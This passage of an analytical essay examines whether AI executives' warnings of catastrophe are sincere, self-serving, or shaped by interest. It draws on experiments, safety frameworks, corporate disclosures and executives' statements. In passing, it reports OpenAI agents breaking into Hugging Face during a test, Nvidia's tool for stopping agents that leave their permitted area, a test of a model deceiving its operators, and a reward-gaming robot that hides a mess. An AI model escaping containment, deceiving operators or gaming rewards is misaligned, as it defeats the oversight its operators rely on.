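Suppose ten small firms like this one close, and their customers, who together spent $500 million a year, have to find another supplier. If the large firm wins half of that business and keeps 40% of the new revenue after the cost of serving those customers, it gains $100 million. After paying $10 million to comply, it is $90 million better off.

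Exempting small firms reverses the result. If the law applies only to firms with more than $500 million in revenue, the small firms pay nothing and stay open, and the large firm loses $10 million. A company trying to raise its rivals' costs should therefore oppose exemptions for small firms.

*Safety or Smoke and Mirrors?*, a September 2026 newsletter article from AI Central, applies the argument to proposals that followed the Hugging Face attack. According to the article, a legal duty of care, compulsory audits and evaluators inside each company would all require legal and compliance staff, whom the leading laboratories can easily afford. That is plausible, but the article doesn't estimate how much the proposals would cost or how many firms would have to pay.

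A rule can also hurt competitors without costing them much money. A closed-model company could comply with a law requiring developers to be able to shut down a dangerous model, but an open-model company could not, however much it spent, because it cannot recall the copies it has released.

Competition from downloadable models has become more serious. Tom's Hardware's *AI safety legislation has a conflict-of-interest problem* cites a September 2026 estimate by Mozilla that the best of them were just over four months behind the leading closed American models. Many downloadable models are Chinese and cheaper to run. In July, OpenAI and Anthropic both warned American policymakers about powerful downloadable Chinese models.

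Kristy Loke, who researches AI governance at King's College London, told Tom's Hardware that it was "very suspicious timing" for American companies to ask for a slower pace. Max von Thun of the Open Markets Institute, which campaigns against monopolies, warned against letting the companies form "a safety cartel". Both still think the companies' safety concerns are genuine, and Loke attributes the calls for a slowdown to a mixture of those concerns and commercial anxiety.

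An executive who sincerely feared catastrophe would want binding rules for every developer, just as one who wanted to burden competitors would. *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds* (2026) points out that one company's precautions are less effective if others do not adopt comparable ones. If Anthropic's model refuses to help someone make a weapon and a competitor's model agrees, the refusal does not protect anyone.

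### Sacks and Clark in October 2025

In October 2025, Jack Clark, an Anthropic co-founder who then led its policy work, published the essay *Technological Optimism and Appropriate Fear*. He argued that people should think of AI systems as mysterious creatures rather than predictable machines, and wrote that some people were spending a lot of money to convince the public otherwise. He also said he was afraid of where the technology was going.

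Sacks answered on social media the next day. He accused Anthropic of "a sophisticated regulatory capture strategy based on fear-mongering" and blamed it for a frenzy of state regulation that he said was damaging startups. Clark replied that working with startups had changed Anthropic's views on regulation and convinced it that a single federal standard was needed.

Amodei gave a more specific answer a week later. He said Anthropic had supported California's new law on advanced AI, the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, partly because it exempted companies with annual revenue below $500 million. He added that harming startups would make no sense because they were among Anthropic's most important customers.

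The exemption is good evidence against the simplest version of Sacks's accusation. The law puts its heaviest duties on Anthropic and companies of similar size, and exempts most startups. As in the numerical example, such a rule costs the large firm money without driving small firms out of business.

Amodei's point about customers is weaker, because "startups" covers two kinds of company. A startup that builds a product on Claude pays Anthropic, while a startup that trains its own model competes with it. Anthropic has a clear interest in protecting the first kind and no obvious interest in protecting the second. A successful startup could also outgrow the exemption, and other states could pass laws without one. So the exchange did not settle whether Anthropic wanted to hold back competitors. It did show that the accusation depends on the details of each law, including who has to comply, and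 Sacks's post did not discuss them. (Anthropic's wider lobbying record is separate evidence.)

### Future dangers and present liability

Kayser-Bril begins his account of displacement with the tobacco industry. In December 1953, executives of American cigarette companies met at the Plaza Hotel in New York to discuss the evidence that smoking was harmful. They decided to ask for more research instead of directly disputing the findings, and other industries later copied them. Kayser-Bril says AI executives do something new by drawing attention to harms that have not happened yet.

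On this view, warnings of catastrophe help companies because lawmakers and journalists have limited time. If a frightening future risk takes up more of that time, they have less left for discrimination, deepfakes or copyright. Lawmakers then write rules for systems that do not exist yet, and companies avoid the cost of fixing the products they already sell. Bristow and colleagues add that a company can appear to ask for regulation while avoiding rules on less advanced technology.

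Kayser-Bril cites a change in official language as evidence. He points out that American government documents from 2016 and European Commission documents from 2021 discussed the risks of AI without mentioning the collapse of society. In September 2023 the Commission's president, Ursula von der Leyen, repeated the wording of the extinction statement and, seconds later, praised the voluntary rules AI companies had designed in the United States. He says she later pushed to weaken much of the European Union's AI Act.

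This sequence shows that the warnings reached the top of the European Commission, but not that they caused the later weakening, which companies and governments also wanted for economic reasons. The AI Act became law in 2024, after the extinction statement, and it includes rules on present harms such as biased hiring systems. Kayser-Bril thinks executives probably noticed that the existential-risk story worked and kept telling it, and he doesn't claim to have found a plan.

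Meta fits the displacement theory poorly. It has agreed to pay up to $18 billion over children's safety, so it has an unusually strong reason to want lawmakers to focus on something else. If warnings of extinction were a good way to divert them, Meta should have been among the first to issue such warnings. But its leaders did not sign the extinction statement, and they have mostly reassured the public. Kayser-Bril himself reports that at a March 2026 trial over whether its products were addictive, Meta used the tobacco industry's old argument that the evidence was too weak.

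### The company that warns becomes the adviser

Bristow and colleagues sum up the companies' message to regulators as "you should be scared out of your mind, and only we can help you". An official who hears that AI could cause a catastrophe will want to know how to prevent it. Few people outside the companies have worked with the most advanced systems, so the official asks the companies, which can then influence which risks count, which tests a model has to pass and what result is good enough.

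Business Standard's *AGI safety paradox* (August 2026) describes how AI developers warn about autonomous systems and then market safeguards for them. Sachin Panicker, the chief AI officer of Fulcrum Digital, a firm that builds software on other companies' models, told the newspaper that the same handful of vendors often supply the benchmarks, the safety documents and the guardrails, which makes them the gatekeepers of what "responsible AI adoption" means.

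Some conflict of interest is hard to avoid. Ashootosh Chand, a partner at the accounting firm Grant Thornton Bharat, told Business Standard that developers are often best placed to understand how their models fail. He thought it reasonable for them to test their own models, but saw a tension when the same company both builds a system and certifies that it is safe.

The newsletter AI Central gives an example of how an adviser's interests might affect the advice. OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face during a test in which, the newsletter says, the company had deliberately disabled safety systems. OpenAI then called for national testing standards, audits and incident reports. None of those measures specifies how a company should isolate an AI system during a test, which is what OpenAI had failed to do. The newsletter infers that the proposals were not mainly meant to prevent another escape.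 This goes too far, because a competent auditor would presumably ask how the company isolates its systems. But the newsletter is right that OpenAI proposed rules for the whole industry after a failure in its own engineering.

### Do warnings of extinction make people care less about present harms?

The displacement claim is the easiest of the four to test. Hoes and Gilardi, political scientists at the University of Zurich, tested part of it in *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms* (2025). They ran three online experiments in 2024 with 10,800 people in total: 3,000 Americans in February, 1,500 Americans and 1,500 Britons in May, and 4,800 Americans in June. Nobody took part in more than one.

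Hoes and Gilardi divided the participants into four groups. One group read five headlines, each with a short introductory text, about AI as an existential threat. Another read about immediate risks such as bias and misinformation, and a third read about AI's benefits. The control group read nothing. The researchers had ChatGPT rewrite real headlines in the style of The New York Times so that differences in writing style would not affect the results.

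Participants then rated existential risks, immediate risks and benefits on up to three measures. "Capability" was how likely AI was to cause the outcome or be capable of causing it, "likelihood" was the chance of the outcome occurring within ten years, and "impact" was how significant it would be if it occurred. The researchers added likelihood and impact after the first experiment because they realised that the capability question might conflate the two.

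The table gives the average effect of reading the existential-risk headlines, compared with reading nothing. The p-value is the probability of an effect at least that large if the headlines made no difference. Hoes and Gilardi adjusted it because they tested many hypotheses. Researchers usually treat a value below 0.05 as statistically significant.

| Rating | Experiment | Scale | Effect | Adjusted p-value |
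|---|---|---|---|---|
| Capability, existential risks | first | 1 to 5 | +0.28 | 0.00 |
| Capability, existential risks | third | 1 to 5 | +0.25 | 0.01 |
| Capability, existential risks | third | 1 to 10 | +0.31 | 0.25 |
| Capability, immediate risks | first | 1 to 5 | +0.18 | 0.00 |
| Capability, immediate risks | third | 1 to 5 | +0.12 | 0.22 |
| Capability, immediate risks | third | 1 to 10 | +0.14 | 0.56 |
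| Impact, immediate risks | second | 1 to 10 | −0.42 | 0.051 |
| Impact, immediate risks | third | 1 to 10 | +0.11 | 0.67 |
| Likelihood, immediate risks | second | 1 to 10 | +0.36 | 0.37 |
| Likelihood, immediate risks | third | 1 to 10 | +0.07 | 0.71 |

The headlines made people somewhat more worried about existential risks, raising their ratings by 0.28 points on a five-point scale, or 7% of its range. Ratings for six of the seven immediate risks also rose, although only one increase was statistically significant after adjustment. If the headlines had distracted people from immediate risks, those ratings should have fallen.

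The exception is the fall of 0.42 in the perceived impact of immediate risks in the second experiment. The distraction theory predicts such a fall, though this one narrowly missed the usual threshold for statistical significance. Perhaps bias seemed less serious to people who had just read about extinction, but the fall did not recur in the third experiment, which was larger and used the same question.

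In the third experiment, participants in every group thought AI was more likely to cause immediate harms than existential ones. They rated the potential impact of the two as about equal.

These results count against the idea that warnings of extinction make ordinary people stop caring about present harms. They would be more convincing if the experiments had imitated distraction more closely. Participants read five headlines once, whereas the public has heard such warnings for years. Participants also answered direct questions about immediate harms, which reminded them of those harms. A distracted person may never think about discrimination unprompted but still call it serious when asked.

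The larger gap is that Hoes and Gilardi measured the concern of individuals, while most critics are worried about institutions. A legislature with limited hearings or a research funder with a fixed budget could move resources from present harms to catastrophic risk even if every voter remained equally worried about both. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026), a review of research on AI and human-like language, likewise says that the experiments leave open what happens to institutions' agendas, funding, expertise and regulatory attention. Hoes herself was careful to say, in the University of Zurich's *Current AI Risks More Alarming than Apocalyptic Future Scenarios*, that discussion of long-term risks does not "automatically" come at the expense of present ones.

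Testing the institutional claim would require counting hearings, bills, grants and enforcement cases before and after the warnings of 2023. It would also require estimating what lawmakers would have done without the warnings, because work on present harms could grow every year and still grow more slowly than it otherwise would have. Some lawmakers are at least aware of the problem. *How could the United Nations Global Digital Compact prevent cultural imposition* reports that the UK House of Lords called fears about human existence exaggerated and said they must not distract policymakers from more immediate issues.

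### What the companies' safety frameworks leave out

AI companies have agendas too, and they publish part of them in safety frameworks, which list the severe risks a company will test for and what it will do if a model becomes too dangerous. If companies favour distant catastrophes over present harms, these lists should show it.

*International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) finds that most frameworks concentrate on advanced hacking, AI systems that act autonomously, and chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. Only a minority cover risks such as large-scale unlawful discrimination or the sexual exploitation of children.

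In *Orphan risks at the frontier of artificial intelligence*, a Future of Being Human preprint from August 2026, the risk researcher Andrew Maynard studied how such gaps arise. He compared safety documents that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta wrote for themselves between 2023 and 2026 with those they wrote to comply with the law. He defines an "orphan risk" as an important risk that nobody takes responsibility for managing. Maynard discloses that he rewrote the paper from a draft by Fable 5, an Anthropic model.

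Maynard's main example is persuasion, meaning the use of AI to change what people believe. In December 2023 OpenAI listed it as one of four risks to track in its risk framework, and rated it on a scale from low to critical. OpenAI removed it in April 2025, when it limited the framework to severe harms, meaning those that kill or gravely injure thousands of people or cause economic losses in the hundreds of billions of dollars. The company said it would handle persuasion through its usage policies and misuse investigations, so it no longer had published thresholds for that risk.

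A similar risk returned in May 2026 as "harmful manipulation", in a new document that OpenAI wrote to meet legal requirements in California and the European Union. The document covered influence operations and election interference. Maynard sees little sign that the danger had suddenly grown, and he concludes that regulators had begun to influence the list.

He identifies four filters that decide whether a risk survives in a framework that a company writes for itself: whether the company can measure it, how severe it is, whether anyone can audit the company's response, and how much dealing with it would cost the company competitively. Harmful manipulation is missing from most of the frameworks that companies chose for themselves, although they describe it fluently when the law requires them to. (The *International AI Safety Report* notes that several developers added sections on it in 2025,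 so the gap has been closing.)

Only the last of the four filters is plainly about commercial interest. The first three could lead an honest safety team to the same list, since a biological weapon is easier to define and test for than a gradual change in public opinion. But a company that applies the severity filter using OpenAI's definition will leave out most present harms, whatever its reason for choosing that definition. An unfair hiring decision, for example, harms one applicant, and even thousands of such decisions would not count as thousands of deaths or grave injuries.

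Independent experts share some of the companies' priorities. *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026) asked 272 experts to choose the three kinds of AI risk that most concerned them for 2025 to 2030. Weapons and cyberattacks came first (26.8%), and most company frameworks cover both. The concentration of power came second (23.5%), followed by disinformation and influence (22.1%). So the companies' emphasis on weapons doesn't need a cynical explanation, but their relative neglect of concentrated power is more suspicious, because they are among the organisations that would hold it.

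### The reply to the distraction argument

Swoboda and colleagues set out the critics' argument as two premises. The first is that talk of existential risk has four effects: it increases hype and investment, lets technology executives dominate policy discussions while they argue for self-regulation, lets companies focus public debate on future risks, and leads politicians to write laws about future AI. The second is that anything with those effects distracts from present harms. For each effect, Swoboda and colleagues ask whether it occurs, whether talk of existential risk causes it, and whether it would distract anyone.

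They accept that investment rose. Funding for generative AI, the kind that produces text and images, grew almost eightfold from 2022 to reach $25.2 billion. But they think ChatGPT is a simpler explanation than warnings of extinction, and they point out that more money could pay for work on both present and future risks. OpenAI released ChatGPT six months before the extinction statement, so ChatGPT explains how the boom began, but the warnings could still have added to it later.

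Tobacco and energy executives also dominated policy discussions, but they played down the risks of their products. Kayser-Bril concludes from this history that AI companies have adopted a new strategy. Swoboda and colleagues conclude instead that officials listen to rich companies whatever they say about risk, so talk of extinction need not be the reason they listen to Altman or Amodei. This second argument is stronger, although talk of extinction could still add to the influence that companies get from their wealth.

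They are less convincing about how companies frame the debate. They note that Google's chief executive, Sundar Pichai, publicly called biased pictures from the company's image generator "unacceptable" in February 2024 and took the feature offline. A single apology is weak evidence about an industry, and Google could hardly have ignored pictures that were already being widely discussed. They also cite a complaint by OpenAI whistleblowers, who alleged that the company's agreements with employees stopped them from warning regulators about safety risks. The philosophers think this suggests that the company was trying to suppress discussion of every harm. Critics could answer that warning about AI in general while silencing staff about particular problems is roughly what they suspect companies of doing.

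Their evidence about politicians comes mostly from 2023 and 2024. President Biden's executive order on AI dealt with bias, fraud and lost jobs. In 2024, California's governor, Gavin Newsom, signed several bills on deepfakes and vetoed one on catastrophic risk, which is the opposite of what the distraction theory predicts. California has since passed a law on catastrophic risk, but it did not have to give up its deepfake laws to do so.

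The second premise assumes that attention to one risk takes attention away from another. Swoboda and colleagues reply that concern about extinction can lead people to examine many other ways AI might go wrong, and that rules on current systems may also reduce future dangers. They concede some trade-offs. For example, removing biased material from training data could be a priority for someone worried about discrimination but ineffective against the loss of human control. They conclude that the distraction claims are "largely unsupported". One of the seven philosophers, Risto Uuk, works at the Future of Life Institute, which organised the 2023 letter calling for a pause.

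Even a complete refutation of the distraction argument would not clear the executives, because the argument is about the effects of their warnings and the accusation is about their motives. An executive could warn of extinction to distract lawmakers and fail. An executive could also promote the companies' interests without intending to, as Bristow and colleagues argue well-meaning academics and campaigners may do when they talk about existential risk.

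## The view that the warnings are sincere and that interest favours reassurance

Other observers disagree with these critics. They think most executives who warn of catastrophe mean it, and that a company that wants to sell AI without interference does better to tell people not to worry. The journalist Garrison Lovely reached this conclusion in *Is the AI Doomsday Narrative the Product of a Big Tech Conspiracy?* (2024) after collecting what the heads of the largest technology companies had said about the risk of human extinction. Most of them had dismissed the risk or avoided the subject.

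Lovely also asked an anonymous employee of a leading AI company whether the founders of such companies took the danger seriously. The employee had discussed it "with basically everyone relevant in very private settings" and thought it was usually "quite a genuine concern". This is weak evidence, because the employee may own shares in the company and executives can mislead their staff as well as the public.

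An employee at a leading AI laboratory has argued that if executives are faking concern, they are doing it to placate their own staff, because the people who know most about the technology tend to worry most. This would still be strategic framing, but aimed at employees instead of investors.

The staff's own fears are easier to confirm. *Mark Zuckerberg says AI doesn't need an industry-wide slowdown* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026) reports that in September 2026 Jacob Coxon, a former Anthropic researcher, accused AI companies of "gambling with our lives". Coxon no longer had a job at Anthropic to protect. His warning is little evidence of whether Amodei shares his fear, but it shows that the fear isn't just something executives recite to investors.

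### Warnings from before the companies were rich

Several founders warned about AI when they had much less to gain from it. Shane Legg discussed the dangers of superintelligent machines in his doctoral thesis in 2008, two years before he started DeepMind with Hassabis and Suleyman. In a June 2011 interview on the internet forum LessWrong, he called AI his "number 1 risk for this century", with an engineered pathogen a close second. He put the chance of human extinction soon after human-level AI arrives at "maybe 5%, maybe 50%", and doubted that anybody had a good estimate. He also gave machines an even chance of reaching human level by 2028. DeepMind was then a small startup with nothing to sell, and Google did not buy it until 2014.

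Musk began warning the public in 2014. In August he wrote on Twitter that AI was "potentially more dangerous than nukes", and in October he told an audience at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) that people developing it were "summoning the demon". He co-founded OpenAI in December 2015 and started xAI in 2023. (He had invested in DeepMind before Google bought it, so he was not a complete outsider in 2014.)

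In February 2015, ten months before OpenAI's launch, Altman wrote on his personal blog that superhuman machine intelligence was "probably the greatest threat to the continued existence of humanity". He thought some other disasters, such as an engineered virus, were more certain to happen but unlikely to kill everyone. Lovely recounts that in June 2015 Altman said AI would most likely lead to the end of the world but that "in the meantime, there'll be great companies".

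Amodei's early work was more technical. In June 2016, while at Google, he and five co-authors published *Concrete Problems in AI Safety*, which describes ways an AI system could cause accidents its designers did not intend. In its running example, a cleaning robot might knock over a vase because going around would take longer, or cover up a mess because its designers had rewarded it for not seeing any. Other problems arise when checking all of a system's work is impractical, when a system learns by trying dangerous actions, and when it meets conditions unlike those of its training. The paper shows that Amodei was studying how to control AI about five years before Anthropic existed, but not that he feared extinction, because he and his co-authors deliberately avoided relying on extreme scenarios.

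The warnings are older than any of these companies. Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares work at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a nonprofit that has studied the dangers of superhuman AI since long before ChatGPT. In *Isn’t this all just fear-mongering by AI leaders*, an online supplement to their 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, they say they told Altman and Musk before OpenAI's founding that the plan seemed foolish and likely to increase the danger. They say they also advised Amodei, before he joined OpenAI, against his push to build ever larger AI systems. By their account, all three men had heard the argument for catastrophe before they had an AI company to promote.

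This history makes it very unlikely that the executives invented their fears in 2023 to sell chatbots. Court cases have since made some of the founders' private emails public, which allows a further check. But someone who believed in 2015 that AI might end humanity may have stopped believing it by 2026. Altman said in November 2023 that he didn't think "we're all going to go extinct", and the 2015 essay doesn't establish what he believes now.

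Early warnings could also attract money and followers. DeepMind's founders approached Peter Thiel at a conference on superhuman AI that Yudkowsky's institute organised, and he became one of their first investors. In 2017 Open Philanthropy, a charitable funder worried about AI risk, gave OpenAI $30 million. Jaan Tallinn, a co-founder of Skype who had long paid for research on extinction risks, led Anthropic's first large investment round in 2021. A founder who dismissed the danger would probably have found it harder to win support from each of these funders, and from the researchers who shared their concern.

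An ambitious person in 2011 would have had little reason to fake a fear of AI for profit, since few investors cared about AI and even fewer about its dangers. The founders' early statements are therefore good evidence of what they believed at the time, but much weaker evidence of what they believed after a decade of competition and fundraising.

### What the heads of the richest companies say

In December 2024, nine of the world's ten most valuable companies were technology firms. Lovely reasoned at the time that if talk of extinction served such companies, their leaders should be among those talking about it most. But of the people then leading these firms, only Musk had said explicitly that AI could threaten humanity's existence.

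Huang has given the firmest reassurances. In 2023 he told The New Yorker that AI was "no different than how microwaves work". By 2026 he was criticising other executives directly. *‘They must be doing it for ulterior reasons’* (Hong, 2026) reports that he told CBS in September there was "a 0% chance" of the world ending in 2030 and called the warnings irresponsible. He said the people issuing them were seeking relief from existing laws rather than asking for new ones.

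Huang also borrows the language of present harms. At an event for the G20 countries that month, he said governments should regulate "actual and pragmatic harm" instead of "hypothetical, theoretical harm" (Hong, 2026, *Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang has emerged as the biggest foil*). Gebru and Bender also want lawmakers to focus on present harms, but they want stricter rules on the companies, whereas Huang wants companies to solve most safety problems themselves.

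His commercial reason is plain enough, since Nvidia sells more chips when nobody slows AI down. But worry sells chips too. About a week after the CBS interview, Nvidia launched a set of tools for controlling AI agents. One of them, Sentry, runs on Nvidia's own processors and is meant to stop an agent within milliseconds if it tries to leave its permitted area. A Nvidia vice president said the tools could have prevented the attack on Hugging Face. Huang can therefore profit from calming people about extinction while also selling protection against smaller failures. (He is back in charge of the company. Its board reinstated him on 23 November 2026, eleven days after he resigned, as Nolan (2026) reported in *Nvidia board votes unanimously to reinstate Jensen Huang*.)

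Zuckerberg's reassurances have become more qualified. In 2016 an interviewer asked him whether fear of an AI takeover was valid or hysterical, and he answered "more hysterical". In April 2024 he said only that nothing the industry would work on in the next year came close to posing an existential risk. On 15 September 2026 he opposed an industry-wide slowdown, arguing that customers would reject AI agents that didn't do what they asked. *Zuckerberg says AI labs can self-regulate, rejects industry slowdown calls* (Mathur, 2026) reports that he also pointed to companies' legal liability for harm and supported independent evaluators. He said Meta had delayed its Muse model for several months to work on safety and security, without asking competitors to do the same.

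That argument works best for faults customers can see. A business will stop paying for an agent that ignores instructions, but it may buy one that follows them in ordinary use and fails only in rare, dangerous circumstances. Customers also have little reason to pay to protect people outside the transaction.

There is unusually direct evidence that Zuckerberg once had a political reason to reassure people about AI. In 2014 he invited Musk to dinner and tried to persuade him to tone down his warnings. The journalist Cade Metz writes in *Genius Makers* that Zuckerberg did not want lawmakers to think companies like Facebook would harm the world by pursuing AI. Zuckerberg also brought researchers, who argued that existing systems could master simple video games but were nowhere near superintelligence. He may have both believed them and wanted to avoid regulation. Musk told the group, "I genuinely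 believe this is dangerous", though some at the table could not tell whether he was posturing.

LeCun was at that dinner, and he kept dismissing the danger for the rest of his time at Meta. In October 2024 he told The Wall Street Journal that the idea of AI threatening humanity was "complete B.S." Meta gave its models away, so it had a lot to lose from rules against publishing them. In late 2025 he left to start a company that builds a different kind of AI from the language models behind ChatGPT. He now gains if investors think language models are a dead end, but he thought so himself before he had the company, and it is one of his scientific reasons for doubting that they will become dangerous.

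The heads of Microsoft and Google are harder to classify. In February 2023 Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, agreed with an interviewer that "runaway AI, if it happens, it's a real problem", and proposed starting with uses where people were clearly in charge. Four months later he told WIRED he was "not at all worried" about the arrival of artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that rivals people at almost every mental task. Microsoft sells AI to other businesses, which gives him a reason to make it sound manageable.

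Pichai told CBS in April 2023 that the downside of AI was that humanity might at some point lose control of it. The programme's narrator then said the remark was about disinformation and fake images, but Lovely could not tell whether Pichai had meant that. In a June 2025 podcast, Pichai called the underlying risk of catastrophe fairly high but offered reassurance about the outcome, saying he was optimistic because people would work together to prevent it as the danger became clear.

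Some executives have said little about extinction. When Apple's chief executive, Tim Cook, was asked about it on television in 2023, he called for regulation without answering the question. Amazon's Andy Jassy praised the benefits of AI in his 2024 letter to shareholders and did not mention extinction. Amazon's founder, Jeff Bezos, called the idea of an AI overlord "overhyped" in 2018, although Amazon later became a major investor in Anthropic.

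The pattern is strong evidence against an industry-wide conspiracy to frighten people. It is less useful for judging Amodei or Altman, because the companies earn money in different ways. Chip sales and advertising do not depend on persuading anyone that a particular model is extraordinarily powerful. A reader who replied to Lovely made this objection by quoting *Open (for Business)*, a 2023 paper on open-source AI by David Gray Widder, Sarah Myers West and Meredith Whittaker. The paper describes how GitHub, a platform for software developers that Microsoft owns, argued for leaving open-source AI unregulated, while OpenAI, in which Microsoft had invested, argued that models above a certain threshold should not be open. Both positions could benefit Microsoft. On this account, executives who warn and those who reassure are both saying what suits their business.

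OpenAI's behaviour in 2024 fits that explanation badly. SB 1047, the California bill on catastrophic risk that Newsom vetoed, would have imposed binding safety duties on developers of the most advanced models. Lovely notes that OpenAI, Google and Meta all opposed it. If Altman had been warning of catastrophe to get strict rules for future models, the bill was a chance to get them. He could have wanted a different rule, such as a federal licence, but OpenAI's opposition suggests that it expected binding regulation to do it more harm than good.

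### What 200 large companies say about AI risk

Executives' interviews are a small and uneven sample, and journalists choose the questions. In *Unmitigated?* (October 2026), Saeri, Graham and colleagues more systematically examined what large companies disclose about AI in their own documents. They studied the world's 100 largest listed companies by market value and a random 100 of the next 900.

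The researchers collected each company's annual report and any other public documents that discussed AI risks or how the company governs AI, 539 documents in all. They searched these for passages about AI, used a language model to sort the passages into 24 kinds of risk, and had people check every classification. A company "acknowledged" a risk if it recognised that the risk existed or was relevant, whether or not it described a response. To estimate the figures for all 1,000 companies, the researchers counted each randomly chosen company nine times, because each represented nine companies. They also emailed 178 companies to ask for corrections and missing documents, and 16 responded.

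Among the top 100 companies, 32% acknowledged no AI risk. The estimate for the top 1,000 is 62% (95% confidence interval: 54% to 70%). The table lists discrimination, the risk companies acknowledged most often, followed by the five risks that the 272 experts in the companion survey expected to cause the most severe harm by 2030. The last row is misalignment, where an AI system acts against the goals of the people who built or use it.

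| Risk | Among the experts' five most severe | Top 100 companies | Top 1,000, estimated |
|---|---|---|---|
| Discrimination | no | 41% | 18.5% |
| Weapons and cyberattacks | yes | 35% | 16.1% |
| False information | yes | 16% | 8.8% |
| Dangerous capabilities | yes | 4% | 0.4% |
| Racing to deploy AI at the expense of safety | yes | 0% | 0.9% |
| Concentration of power | yes | 0% | 0% |
| Misalignment | no | 2% | 0.2% |

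Across all the risks they could compare, Saeri and colleagues found no correlation between how severe experts thought a risk was and how many companies mentioned it. The exception was weapons and cyberattacks, which experts considered severe and many companies mentioned. But that category includes cheaper malware as well as biological weapons, so many of the companies were probably thinking of ordinary hackers.

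If frightening talk about AI attracted investors, large companies would have a reason to put it in their annual reports, but few do. Most of them lack that reason, however, because only 15 of the 200 build general-purpose AI. Although 86 build specialised AI for uses such as banking or drug development (a company can do both), a bank that omits human extinction from its annual report is not necessarily hiding anything, because it may consider the subject irrelevant to banking.

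The general-purpose developers are the better test because they are among the companies best able to know about misalignment. Of the 13 in the top 100, which include Google's parent company, Meta and Alibaba, 11 acknowledged discrimination, a present harm, and only two acknowledged misalignment. Critics who say AI companies talk about distant catastrophe to avoid discussing bias would have predicted the reverse.

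Thirteen companies are too few to settle much. The review leaves out OpenAI and Anthropic, two of the companies whose leaders warn most, because neither had listed its shares when the researchers drew their sample. The documents date from early 2026, before the attack on Hugging Face. The 62% of companies that did not mention a risk did not tell anyone it was small.

### Whether fear drives away business

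Most companies try hard not to frighten people about what they sell. In January 1954, American tobacco companies said in a newspaper advertisement that they believed their products were "not injurious to health". Oil companies spent years casting doubt on climate change, though researchers who compared their internal forecasts with their public statements found that some of the companies had understood the danger well.

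The computer scientist Roman Yampolskiy (2021), in *AI Risk Skepticism*, expected the AI industry to behave like the tobacco and oil industries. He argued that executives and researchers whose careers and stock options depend on AI would find it hard to accept that it might be unsafe, and would fear that any concession could lead to higher safety costs, a slowdown or a ban. Yampolskiy asserts the comparison rather than testing it, and he writes as someone already convinced that AI is dangerous. Still, he described these incentives two years before Altman, Hassabis and Amodei signed the extinction statement, so either they spoke against their interests as he understood them or he had misjudged those interests.

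Some evidence suggests that fear of AI hurts the industry. In November 2025 the Financial Times reported that several large insurers, including AIG and WR Berkley, had asked American regulators for permission to exclude AI from some corporate policies. The insurers were worried about large claims, and that one faulty model could cause losses at thousands of companies at once. Companies that cannot insure their use of AI have a reason to use less of it.

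Voters have become more hostile too. Mint's *Jensen Huang resisted calls to slow AI* (2026) reports that Democrats who wanted tighter controls on data centres made major gains in the November 2026 midterm elections. Several incoming governors support pauses or restrictions on new projects. Local opponents complain mainly about electricity bills and water, so their votes are poor evidence of how warnings about extinction affect voters. But Anthony Aguirre, who runs the Future of Life Institute, thinks the opposition could build support for limits on advanced AI, and executives who frighten the public make that more likely.

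Anthropic's public offering is the obvious counterexample. Its shares rose 17% on the first day even though the prospectus warned about losing control of AI. Investors might have paid even more without the warning, but more likely they cared much more about the company's revenue and were not troubled by warnings that would frighten off a cigarette buyer.

The comparison with tobacco has other limits. A warning that an AI model is dangerous can advertise its abilities, which a warning about cigarettes cannot do. Tobacco companies were also denying harm from the product they were selling at the time, while an AI executive can warn about a future model without admitting anything about the current one. Altman did so in November 2023, when he said on a panel that "current models are fine" and that heavy regulation probably would not be needed for a couple of generations of models. Such warnings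 might worry legislators without giving customers a reason to cancel.

The tobacco comparison therefore supports the sincerity of some warnings more than others. An executive who says the company's current product could help someone make a biological weapon is inviting regulation and lawsuits. That executive has a stronger claim to be speaking against interest than one who says a product ten years away might be catastrophic, because the distant warning carries very little risk for the speaker.

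### Why a motive does not decide whether a claim is true

Huang told CBS that talk of the end of the world "makes no sense to me, so they must be doing it for ulterior reasons". Even if he is right about their motives, the danger could be real. People sometimes tell the truth because they profit from it, as when a burglar-alarm salesman correctly tells a homeowner that there have been break-ins nearby.

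Yudkowsky and Soares make the same point about the executives they criticise. They think suspicion of technology executives is reasonable, and note that Altman, testifying to Congress in 2023, left out the threat to humanity he had written about in 2015. But they argue that whether a CEO can raise money by discussing danger reveals little about how a very intelligent machine would behave. Learning that requires asking about the technology, such as whether anyone can build an AI that stays friendly after surpassing human intelligence.

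A speaker's motive matters when the audience is relying on the speaker's word. Suppose, using invented figures, that a listener thinks there is a 10% chance that AI is on course for catastrophe, and an executive warns that it is. The listener believes the executive would be 90% likely to say this if it were true and 30% likely if it were false. The warning should then raise the listener's estimate from 10% to 25%, since (0.1 × 0.9) / (0.1 × 0.9 + 0.9 × 0.3) = 0.25.

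Now suppose the listener discovers that warnings are so profitable that the executive would be 90% likely to give one whether or not the danger was real. The warning is then no longer evidence of danger, so the estimate should go back to 10%. It should not fall to zero, because a motive for warning is not evidence against the danger. The same is true of reassurance. If Huang would say there was no chance of catastrophe whatever the evidence, his saying so should not change the listener's estimate.

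An executive's motive matters much less when other people can check the argument. If Amodei publishes a test in which a model deceives its operators, independent researchers can repeat it, and their result won't depend on whether he published it out of fear or to attract investors. His motive could still affect which tests he publishes, so the researchers would also want to know about the ones he left out.

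Lovely calls it a good instinct to ignore executives altogether and listen to people with no stake in the answer, and he names Bengio as someone to listen to, but he thinks executives' statements, and how they change, are still informative. Yudkowsky and Soares point to others outside the companies, including Lina Khan. In 2023, while she chaired the Federal Trade Commission, the American competition and consumer-protection agency, Khan put the chance of AI killing everyone at about 15%. Her job was to police large companies, so she had no obvious reason to promote them.

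People outside the companies can also be wrong, and some have stakes of their own. Yudkowsky and Soares say, correctly, that they had no corporate incentive when they began warning about AI, but they now have a book to sell and an institute that depends on donations. Khan was not an AI researcher and may have based her 15% estimate partly on what the executives said. If so, it would not be independent confirmation of their claims.

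## The view that interest shapes what leaders sincerely believe

On a third view, interest influences what executives come to believe about AI risk. Executives decide which experts to trust, which forecasts to read closely and which objections to answer while running companies that do better under some conclusions than others, and the company's needs can influence each of those decisions. Critics who call the warnings a strategy and defenders who call them sincere both picture an executive who first forms a belief and then either reports it or hides it.

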